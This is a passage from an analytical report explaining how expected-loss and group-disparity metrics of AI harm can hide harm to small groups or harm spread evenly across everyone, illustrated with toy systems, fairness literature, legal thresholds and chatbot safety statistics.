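# What average and between-group measures of AI harm fail to show

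## What a harm measure takes in and what it leaves out

AI systems can cause harms ranging from a wrongly refused loan to a disaster that kills much of humanity. To compare systems or decide whether one is fit for release, researchers, companies and regulators often reduce a system's harm to a single number. One common choice is expected loss, which weights each harm by its probability and adds up the results for everyone affected. Another is a disparity metric, which compares how badly different groups fare, such as men and women or the old and the young.

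An expected-loss figure adds up harm across people, so a system that harms a few people severely can score the same as one that harms many people slightly. A system that harms everyone equally scores as well on a disparity metric as one that harms nobody, because the metric measures only differences between groups.

### The harm table

In principle, both kinds of measure start from the same harm table, which has a row for each person and a column for each way things could turn out. Each column has a probability, and each cell holds the harm that the person suffers if things turn out that way. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, used a similar table to compare public policies, but filled the cells with how well off people are rather than how much harm they suffer.

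Bovens's example is food safety. Three people eat a raw food such as milk or eggs. Three outcomes are equally likely, and anyone who gets a contaminated portion dies. Here are three of the cases rewritten as harm, with 1 for a death and 0 for no harm. Each cell lists one person's harm in outcomes 1, 2 and 3.

| | Focused risk | Anti-correlated risk | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
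| Person 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Person 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Under focused risk, person 1 dies whatever happens. Bovens's example is a food that is dangerous only to the elderly. Under anti-correlated risk, exactly one person dies, and it could be any of the three. Under correlated risk, either an outbreak kills all three or no one is harmed.

Reducing a table to a single number requires averaging, which can start with either the rows or the columns. Averaging along the rows, over outcomes, gives each person's chance of dying. This is 1, 0 and 0 under focused risk, and 1/3 for everyone under both anti-correlated and correlated risk. The last two cases look identical because the row averages don't show who dies together. Averaging down the columns, over people, gives the share of people who die in each outcome. This is always 1/3 under both focused and anti-correlated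 risk, so those two cases look identical because the share doesn't show which people die.

Averaging in either order gives 1/3 for all three tables. (Bovens's figure is 2/3 because the cells there hold wellbeing rather than harm.) Bovens adds a fourth policy, regulation, under which nobody dies but everyone is certain to lose a third of a life's wellbeing, and its average is also 1/3. Economists call the two approaches ex ante (judging by people's risks before the outcome is known) and ex post (judging by what then happens to them). The choice between them doesn't affect a plain average, but it starts to matter once an analyst gives extra weight to the worst cells.

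A harm measure leaves information out even before any averaging, when the analyst decides what to record. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people's appetite for risk may differ considerably if they measure harm by quality of life rather than lives lost. Many fairness metrics involve a similar, less visible choice. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that metrics built on counts of right and wrong decisions implicitly assume that a favourable decision does equal good or harm to everyone who receives it. A loan, for example, does not do equal good to a borrower who will repay it and one who will default.

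### The basic measures

Write $h_{is}$ for the harm to person $i$ in outcome $s$, $p_s$ for the probability of that outcome, and $n$ for the number of people. Let harm be all or nothing for now, so that every $h_{is}$ is 1 or 0. Person $i$'s individual risk is their probability of coming to harm:

$$r_i = \sum_s p_s h_{is}$$

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, define a person's risk of death in the same way. They list every set of people who might die together, then add up the probabilities of the sets that include that person. If harm comes in degrees, the same formula gives the person's expected harm.

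Expected loss is the average of these risks over everyone:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives the expected number of victims, which carries the same information as long as the population stays fixed. The group average $L_g$ is the same calculation for the $n_g$ members of one group $g$:

$$L_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} r_i$$

A disparity metric then compares the group averages, by subtracting or by dividing. The gap is the difference between the worst-off group and the best-off group:

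$$\text{gap} = \max_g L_g - \min_g L_g$$

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which deals with systems that process images of faces, measures the gap in error rates as the highest false positive rate in any group minus the lowest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes criteria that compare error rates from statistical parity (or demographic parity), which compares how often each group gets a given decision. *Fairness vs Performance* treats many of these criteria as special cases of one requirement, that some expected value be equal across groups. Most of what is true of the gap in average harm is therefore also true of those criteria.

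Ratios need a little more care than differences, because they can change greatly depending on whether we compare the rates of harm or the rates of avoiding it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in one group are harmed and 2 in 1,000 in another. The difference is 0.001 either way. The ratio of the harm rates is 2, which sounds alarming, but the ratio of the rates of avoiding harm is 0.998/0.999, or very nearly 1, which sounds like perfect equality.

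### Four systems

The example used throughout the rest of this report has 1,000 people, 50 in a small group S and 950 in a larger group M. Each person is either harmed or not, and the harm is equally bad for everyone who suffers it. The type of harm doesn't affect the arithmetic.

System A harms each member of S with probability 0.40 and never harms anyone in M. System B harms each person with probability 0.02, and System C harms each person with probability 0.40. In these three systems, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. System D has a 0.02 probability of harming all 1,000 people in a single disaster, and otherwise harms no one.

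For System A the expected loss is

$$L = \frac{50 \times 0.40 + 950 \times 0}{1000} = 0.02$$

and the gap is 0.40 − 0 = 0.40. In the other three systems everybody has the same individual risk, so the expected loss equals that risk and the gap is zero.

| System | Risk in S | Risk in M | Expected victims | Expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | 0.40 | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
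| B: scattered harm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 400 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D: rare shared disaster | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 | 0 |

The expected loss is the same under A and B, but a member of S is twenty times as likely to be harmed under A as under B, while a member of M is completely safe under A. This objection to averages is much older than modern AI. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) observed that the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths do nothing to promote an equal sharing of risk. Gajdos and colleagues give the example of flood defences. People may think a levee that makes one neighbourhood completely safe and leaves the rest of the city exposed is worse than a longer system that lowers the risk everywhere, but a count of expected lives saved does not reflect that preference.

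Somebody who sees only the gap cannot tell B from C, although C has twenty times as many expected victims, and would rank C above A. An operator who replaced System A with System C would cut the gap from 0.40 to zero without making anyone safer. This is an extreme case of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off worse off. Real classifiers can do something similar. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a model that returns the same answer for every person, and so meets demographic parity while its risk of error is as high as it can be.

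A reader with both figures could tell A, B and C apart, but could not tell B from D. Each person faces the same risk in B as in D, and the only difference is whether people are harmed separately or all at once.

Each step in calculating the gap between groups discards information from the full harm table. If each of 1,000 people may or may not come to harm, there are $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes, so the full table for System B is too large to write out, although System D's needs only two columns. Averaging over outcomes reduces the table to 1,000 individual risks and removes the correlations. Averaging those risks within groups leaves two numbers and removes any differences among members of S. Subtracting one number from the other gives the gap, which doesn't show the level of harm. Expected loss weights the same two group averages by group size, so the average for S gets only 5 percent of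 the weight here.

### Where the two habits come from

The practice of adding up harms comes from risk analysis and decision theory. An engineer assessing a plant lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and looks for ways to reduce the total. A decision theorist ranks options by the probability-weighted value of their results. Much of AI safety, which is concerned above all with severe and catastrophic harm from advanced systems, has adopted this approach. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes and argues against a popular view that the field is simply a branch of safety engineering, whose tasks include reducing a system's aggregate risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. It adds that limits on risk probably draw most on the principle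 of utility, since they concern general welfare more than individual liberties.

Expected loss is still an ideal for advanced AI systems, and it is not yet routinely estimated. Koessler and colleagues found that companies with set limits had based them on what a model can do. They also judged direct estimates of risk highly unreliable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies credit for stating their risk tolerance for every risk as severity multiplied by probability, which amounts to an expected loss, and one framework scored 0 percent on that item.

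Risk analysis has always covered more than total harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a limit on individual risk in the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

The practice of comparing groups comes from anti-discrimination law. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The disparate impact ratio, now a convention across fairness research, grew out of this rule, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). If escaping harm counts as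 being selected, System A fails the test because 60 percent of S escape harm compared with 100 percent of M, a ratio of 0.60. System C harms people in S at the same rate as System A does, but it passes with a ratio of 1 because it harms people in M at that rate too.

Researchers still use the disparate impact ratio, but US regulators are retreating from the idea behind it. The Federal Trade Commission will no longer bring discrimination cases that rest on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines.

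Fairness metrics are the most common measures in AI ethics, which tends to address present-day harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, searched the literature up to August 2023 and collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Of these measures, 46.4 percent concerned fairness. Some of the paper's definitions of harm depend on comparing groups. Quality-of-service harm, for instance, occurs when a system "disproportionately" underperforms for certain groups, so a service that is equally bad for everybody does not count.

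The two fields overlap, and many people work in both. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says they differ mostly in emphasis. But someone trained in one field will tend to use the kind of measure that is common there.

### When an omission is a blind spot

None of this makes either kind of number defective yet. Nobody objects, for example, that an expected-loss figure leaves out people's surnames. Sen (2011) argues in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that every procedure for reaching a collective decision uses some kinds of information and has to ignore others. Majority voting, in Sen's example, uses people's votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor the voters are, or how strongly they feel. Calling an omission a blind spot implies that the omitted thing matters, which is a value judgement that no formula can supply.

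Someone who believes that only totals matter will say that A and B are equally bad, so the shared figure of 0.02 hides nothing. Someone who wants to know only whether a bank treats men and women alike can say that a gap of zero correctly answers their question, and that the quality of the bank's service is a separate question. Koessler and colleagues write that the choice of a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which can significantly affect which risks pass and is "rarely made explicit".

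The judgement may also depend on what the harm is. Bovens compares a correlated risk that may kill all three people with an anti-correlated risk that is certain to kill one, and does not give a single answer about which is worse. If the harm is death, an analyst may care most about avoiding the outcome in which everyone dies. If the harm is a ruinous medical bill, the same analyst may prefer the correlated risk, because the anti-correlated risk leaves one person destitute while the other two pay nothing.

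## How an expected-loss figure hides harm to a small group

Systems A and B have the same expected loss because a population average weights each group by its size. If $s_g$ is the share of people who belong to group $g$, then

$$L = \sum_g s_g L_g$$

When the average harm in one group changes by $d$ and the other groups stay as they were, the overall figure moves by the group's share times that change:

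$$\Delta L = s_g d$$

For example, a system might make errors in 2 percent of cases overall but none for speakers of one uncommon language, who make up 0.1 percent of users. If an update makes it fail in every case for those speakers only, $d$ is 1, the largest possible change. But $s_g$ is 0.001, so the overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, from 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

A developer is unlikely to notice. In a test of 10,000 randomly drawn cases, the measured error rate differs from the true rate by chance, typically by about one standard error:

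$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0014$$

That is 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect of the update. If the developer compared the old and new versions on separate samples, each sample would need about 160,000 cases for the rise to reach two standard errors. Yet the failure is already plain in the smaller test. About ten of the 10,000 cases come from speakers of that language, and the new version gets all ten wrong. Anyone who had recorded the language of each case could see this in a moment. (Finding groups that nobody has labelled, as researchers in clinical AI try to do, is harder.)

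Improvements for other people can completely hide the harm to a small group. If the same update cut the error rate for everyone else from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, the overall rate would fall to 1.9 percent, and the developer could truthfully report an improvement.

An average does put some limit on how badly a group can be faring. Since no group's harm is below zero, $s_g L_g$ cannot exceed $L$, and so

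$$L_g \le \frac{L}{s_g}$$

The limit is very loose for small groups. An expected loss of 0.02 is compatible with certain harm to every member of any group that makes up 2 percent or less of the population. Group S makes up 5 percent, so its limit is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, which is exactly the risk its members face under System A.

Even someone who cares only about total harm has a reason to want the breakdown by group. A failure confined to one language may be easy to fix, but the overall figure doesn't show where the failure is.

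### Faces and chatbots

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. IBM's system misclassified 12.1 percent of all faces, but 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen the photographs so that about a fifth showed darker-skinned women. If only 5 percent had, the same error rate for that group would have added only 1.7 points to the overall figure. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points since the breakdown was published.

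People outside AI companies still do much of the work of evaluating social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most from third parties. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only the company that runs a chatbot can see how many of its users are in a particular kind of trouble.

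OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These small shares represent many people because ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had not changed by then, they come to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people, with some overlap. A STAT article that appears in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) still used the same shares in April 2026, and warned that the shift from text to voice will probably increase the threat to mental health.

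These figures count people who show signs of a crisis, so we can't tell from them how many people the chatbot harmed. They are also rough. OpenAI cautions that for such rare events a small change in the measurement method can shift the estimate a lot, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people who are not in danger.

The result also depends on whether the error rate is per user or per message. The 0.07 percent of users with possible psychosis or mania account for only 0.01 percent of messages, so a per-message rate gives this group a seventh of the weight that a per-user rate would. If ChatGPT mishandled every one of those messages, its overall failure rate per message would rise by 0.01 percentage points.

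OpenAI therefore tests such conversations separately. It chose more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and an earlier version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 27 percent of them, compared with 92 percent for an updated version. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Even if every message in the 0.01 percent had improved by the full 65 percentage points, the overall rate would have moved by only 0.0065 percentage points, which no test of ordinary messages would detect. Grading adds more noise, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

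A low average can hide a small group of heavy users. According to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2 percent of them use it for more than three hours straight. If 2 percent spent three hours on it every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average, so a reader who saw only the average could not tell whether such a group existed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both numbers.

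Neither number shows whether safeguards work for the few teenagers who most need them. On the day OpenAI's report came out, Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the result, saying that the link between accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A dozen accounts are too few to give a failure rate, but testing them revealed a possible failure that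 average minutes of use could not show.

### Cut-offs on totals

Laws and company policies often set a threshold for the harm from a single event instead of estimating expected loss. A small group may have too few members to reach that threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

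Suppose the harm in the running example is a serious injury, and everyone a system injures is a victim of a single incident of a listed kind. The law's definition requires more than 50 victims. System A can never meet it, because A can injure at most the 50 members of S. System B will almost always injure close to 20 people, so it will fall short too. System C meets the definition with about 400 victims, and System D meets it whenever its disaster occurs. But if each injury is a separate incident, as it would be for people harmed in separate conversations, C also falls outside the definition.

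Harm that builds up through many small incidents is therefore never catastrophic under SB 53, however large the total. If a chatbot contributed to 5,000 suicides in a year, each through a separate conversation, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law.

The law does cover some smaller harms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and a single injury is enough to trigger this if it results from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves). The legislature also wanted the law to be narrow, and its findings call for targeted interventions that avoid burdening smaller companies. Injured people can still go to court. OpenAI reported in a February 2026 update that a court had recently brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT together in a single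 California proceeding. But the threshold of 50 looks harder to revisit, because the law's annual review doesn't include it. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates only to the definitions of which models and developers fall under the law.

Silva and Oduro (2026) describe a similar gap in companies' own safety frameworks in *Whose Safety?*. The frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, they write, and most have no trigger for discriminatory harm. A model could perform far worse for one racial group, or systematically disadvantage Black people in housing or employment, without reaching any threshold that obliges the company to act. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee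 to review it, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. NVIDIA's "at scale" condition may still exclude discrimination against a small enough group.

Silva and Oduro see the same narrow focus in research. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

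Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this split follows from their definitions, because they count most work on social bias as ethics. They also did not count a general reference to catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. We would expect many more papers on catastrophe if AI safety researchers were neglecting small groups because they were focused on total deaths. There is better evidence that safety researchers mostly measure models. About 94 percent of the safety papers used automated metrics, and about 1 percent used data from human participants. An automated test yields an average over the cases its designers included, so a group they never considered will not get its own figure.

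Silva and Oduro link the neglect of subgroups to total utilitarianism, which they attribute to the movement behind AI safety. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. But that sum gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, including that of minorities. A company that sets no level of discrimination that would trigger action is failing to count some harms, and a consistent utilitarian would object to that too.

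### The case for the total

The standard argument for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted value of the possible results, and that society's ranking also takes this form. Harsanyi then added that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, society must be indifferent too. From these premises it follows that society's ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking):

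$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

In outline, the proof starts from the requirement that society be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society's valuation of a prospect can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities, $u_1$ to $u_n$. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two, and society's valuation must also be halfway between its own two values. At any other odds, both are averages weighted by those odds. A function that preserves all such averages must be linear, which gives the weighted sum.

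Equal weights also require assuming that we can compare one person's harm with another's and should treat everyone alike. If we accept this and define harm as lost utility, ranking by $W$ is the same as ranking by expected loss. Changing from System B to System A raises the risk for each of the 50 people in S by 0.38, which adds 19 expected victims. It also lowers the risk for each of the 950 people in M by 0.02, which removes 19. A defender of totals will ask why the 19 added in S should count for more than the 19 removed in M.

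The theorem holds only if the cells of the harm table record how bad each harm is. If losing all of one's savings is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of them, the numbers in the table have to reflect that. Some objections to averages are really objections to tables that record dollars or error counts instead, and Harsanyi's supporters can agree with those objections.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. When two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, a society that treats them alike is indifferent about who gets it. If that society ranks prospects by expected utility, it must also be indifferent between giving the thing to the first person outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought this was wrong because the coin toss gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted expected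 utility for individuals but rejected the premise that society must follow it.

System A is easy to turn into a case of this kind. Instead of always exposing the members of S, the operator could draw 50 of the 1,000 people at random and expose them to the 40 percent risk. The number of victims would have exactly the same probability distribution as before, with an average of 20, but everyone's individual risk before the draw would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Expected loss is the same with or without the lottery. (Bovens's tables of focused and anti-correlated risk differ in the same way.)

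Defenders of Harsanyi can argue that once the operator has picked the 50 people, they are in the position that the members of S were in under System A, so anybody who objected to System A should want to draw again after every draw. Diamond's supporters answer that history matters, because these 50 had the same chance of escaping as everyone else and the members of S never did. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argues that unfair treatment is itself a harm to a person, so it belongs in the table alongside the injury. Adding up the harms then favours the lottery, and Harsanyi's premises can be kept. This would be a large change in practice, because analysts who count injuries or errors do not count unfairness.

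### Comparing burdens person by person

A lottery would satisfy Diamond, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to letting many small benefits outweigh one person's heavy loss. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, develops that objection for negligence law. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden $B$ is less than the loss $L$ that it would prevent, multiplied by the probability $P$ of that loss. When many people are involved, the usual reading adds up both sides, so that the failure is negligent if

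$$\sum_i B_i < \sum_i P_i L_i$$

In one of the article's invented cases, a company can spend $1,001 to remove a 10 percent risk of $10,000 in damage to the property of a town's only resident. The resident's expected harm is $1,000, a dollar less than the precaution costs, so on the usual reading the company may leave the resident exposed. But 100 shareholders would each pay just $10.01 of that cost.

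The article's alternative compares individual stakes before totals. It ranks the burdens of the precaution from highest to lowest, does the same for the expected harms of going without it, and compares the top entry on each list. If they differ by more than a tolerance $E$, the method favors the side with the larger stake. Otherwise, it treats them as a tie and compares the next pair. It uses the totals only if every pair is a tie. In the lone resident's case, the first comparison is between an expected harm of $1,000 and a burden of $10.01, so the company must take the precaution under any tolerance below about $990.

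The article defends this rule partly on grounds of equality, since the precaution would leave each shareholder about $10 poorer, while going without it would leave the resident $1,000 poorer in expectation. It also appeals to impartiality, because someone who did not yet know whether they would be a shareholder or the resident would probably vote for the precaution. This second argument is weakened by the fact that someone with an equal chance of being any of the 101 people would expect to lose $9.91 with the precaution and $9.90 without it. A person who dislikes risk would pay the extra cent, but the article assumes for simplicity that people are neutral about risk. Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment to argue for judging by the total.

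The rule can also disadvantage large numbers of people. In another invented case, a seller called Kima could spend $10,000 on a safer envelope and spare each of 1,000,001 buyers a 1 percent risk of a paper cut that costs $1 to treat. The buyers' total expected harm is one cent more than Kima's burden, so on the usual reading Kima is negligent. The rule instead compares Kima's $10,000 with each buyer's expected harm of one cent, which favors Kima. The article calls this a hard case and allows that regulators might still require the safer design. With a billion buyers, the total expected harm would be $10 million, but the comparison between individuals would be the same.

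Court cases give the approach some support. In the 1970s Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto would cost $137 million in all and prevent only $49.5 million of harm, but the jury still found it negligent. In a later case over Scripto cigarette lighters, the plaintiff, Maria Calles, argued both that childproofing would have cost $50 million and prevented at least $200 million in damages, and that it would have added only cents to the price of a lighter. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could infer negligence.

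The article argues that a comparison of individuals would have favoured Ford's safety feature, but Ford's figures alone do not show this. At $11 per vehicle, $137 million would pay for the feature in about 12.5 million vehicles. The $49.5 million of harm averages about $4 per vehicle, which is less than the feature's $11 cost. The argument works only if some people faced far more risk than the average, or each death and injury is given a higher dollar value, or the comparison uses what the victims actually suffered.

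Systems A and B have the same expected number of victims, but the rule can still choose between them. A change from A to B would lower the risk of each member of S by 0.38 and raise the risk of each member of M by 0.02, so the rule favours B if the tolerance is below 0.36. If the only alternative to A were instead a system that exposed all 1,000 people to a risk of 0.04, the change would lower the risk of each member of S by 0.36 and raise the risk of each member of M by 0.04. With any tolerance below 0.32, the rule would favour this change, even though it would double the expected number of victims from 20 to 40.

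Each of those victims would be as badly off as a victim in S. Someone who judges ex post can therefore say that the rule compares the wrong things. On this view, the strongest complaint under either system belongs to someone who was actually harmed. Those complaints are equally strong, so the choice should depend on how many people each system harms.

The article's partial answer is to let the tolerance grow with the difference between the totals. The totals for A and B are equal, so the tolerance would be small and B would be chosen. If A is compared with the system with 40 expected victims, the tolerance would be larger and A could still be chosen. How fast the tolerance should grow depends on how many extra victims one would accept to spare 50 people a 40 percent risk.

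## How a between-group gap misses harm that falls on everyone

A change from System B to System C raises everyone's risk from 0.02 to 0.40 but leaves the gap at zero. If the average harm in every group rises by the same amount $c$, then for any two groups $g$ and $k$

$$(L_g + c) - (L_k + c) = L_g - L_k$$

A between-group gap doesn't change when both groups' harm rates rise by the same number of points, however large the rise. The groups can start with different rates, so if the rates rise from 10 and 5 percent to 95 and 90 percent, the gap is still 5 points. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no gap between any two groups.

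### Ratios can improve as harm rises

A ratio does change when harm rises for everyone, but it can change for the better. Adding 20 points to harm rates of 10 and 5 percent makes them 30 and 25 percent, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2. The same thing happens whenever the rates differ, because

$$\frac{L_g + c}{L_k + c} = 1 + \frac{L_g - L_k}{L_k + c}$$

As $c$ grows, the numerator of the last fraction stays the same and the denominator gets larger, so the ratio moves towards 1. A company that had promised to bring the ratio below 1.25 could keep its promise by harming an extra 20 percent of the people in each group.

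When two groups' rates of harm grow in proportion, their ratio stays the same. If the rates rise from 2 and 1 percent to 20 and 10 percent, the gap between them grows tenfold. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where they are at 20 and 10. Measured by ratios, the two societies are equally unequal. Many people would prefer the first overall, but Temkin thinks it is hard to deny that it is the more unequal one.

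Ratios also depend on whether we count the people harmed or the people who escape. When harm rises equally for both groups, the ratio of harm rates moves towards 1, which would mean equality, while the ratio of the rates of escaping harm moves away from it:

| Harm rates | Gap | Ratio of harm rates | Ratio of rates of escaping harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 30% and 25% | 5 points | 1.20 | 0.93 |
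| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 1.06 | 0.50 |

Counting the people who escape harm helps only if the groups differed to begin with. In that case, the ratio between groups gets worse as harm rises. Under Systems B and C, the groups have equal rates, so the ratio is exactly 1 whether we count the people harmed or the people who escape harm.

### Refusing everyone

A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies not only demographic parity but also equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalized odds compares only people who are alike in the respect that matters, such as whether they would repay a loan. Write $Y$ for the truth about a person (1 if they would repay), $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 if the lender accepts them) and $A$ for their group. Equalized odds requires that for any two groups $a$ and $b$

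$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

A lender that refuses everyone meets this criterion perfectly, because every acceptance rate is zero. So does a lender that accepts everyone or tosses a coin for each applicant. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that random and constant classifiers always satisfy equalized odds.

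Refusing every applicant may not close a gap in total error rates. Suppose 60 percent of applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 percent in another. Refusing everyone is then wrong for 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, a gap of 20 points. But deciding by coin toss would close the gap, because it would be wrong about half the time in both groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools that report a ratio of this kind. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), a published audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. These ratios compare selection rates as the four-fifths rule does, so a tool that selects 1 percent of every group and one that selects 40 percent of every group both have impact ratios of 1.

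The city's rules also require employers to publish the selection rates, so a careful reader could tell these two tools apart. A low rate is not necessarily harmful, since an employer with one vacancy and 100 applicants can hire only 1 percent of them. A more serious problem is that these figures don't measure whether the tool chooses suitable people. A tool that picks 40 percent of applicants at random could have the same selection rates and impact ratios as one that picks the best 40 percent. If an employer switched from picking the best applicants to picking at random, good candidates in every group would lose out, but the figures would stay the same.

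### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers were debating this kind of equality long before computer scientists began to measure it. Some egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself. If half the people in the world were blind, blinding everyone else would remove the inequality, so on this view it would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help nobody. Many people find that absurd, and Derek Parfit (2012) calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

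Egalitarians often reply that equality is only one of the things they value, and that blinding the sighted would obviously make the world worse overall. Parfit does not think this is enough, because a moral theory can imply the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. If blinding the sighted would not be good in any way, a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken.

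The reply helps someone who judges a system only by its gap even less. An egalitarian can weigh equality against people's sight, but a gap doesn't show how well anyone fares, so someone who looks only at the gap has nothing to weigh against equality.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. One of its examples is cancer screening. To use hypothetical numbers, suppose a system detects 90 percent of cancers in one group and 75 percent in another. A developer could close the gap by finding more cancers in the second group, perhaps with better data or a better model. It would be much easier to raise the threshold for flagging a scan in the first group until the system detected only 75 percent of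 their cancers too. For every 100 people with cancer in that group, 15 more would go undiagnosed, and nobody in the second group would benefit.

### Evidence from face images

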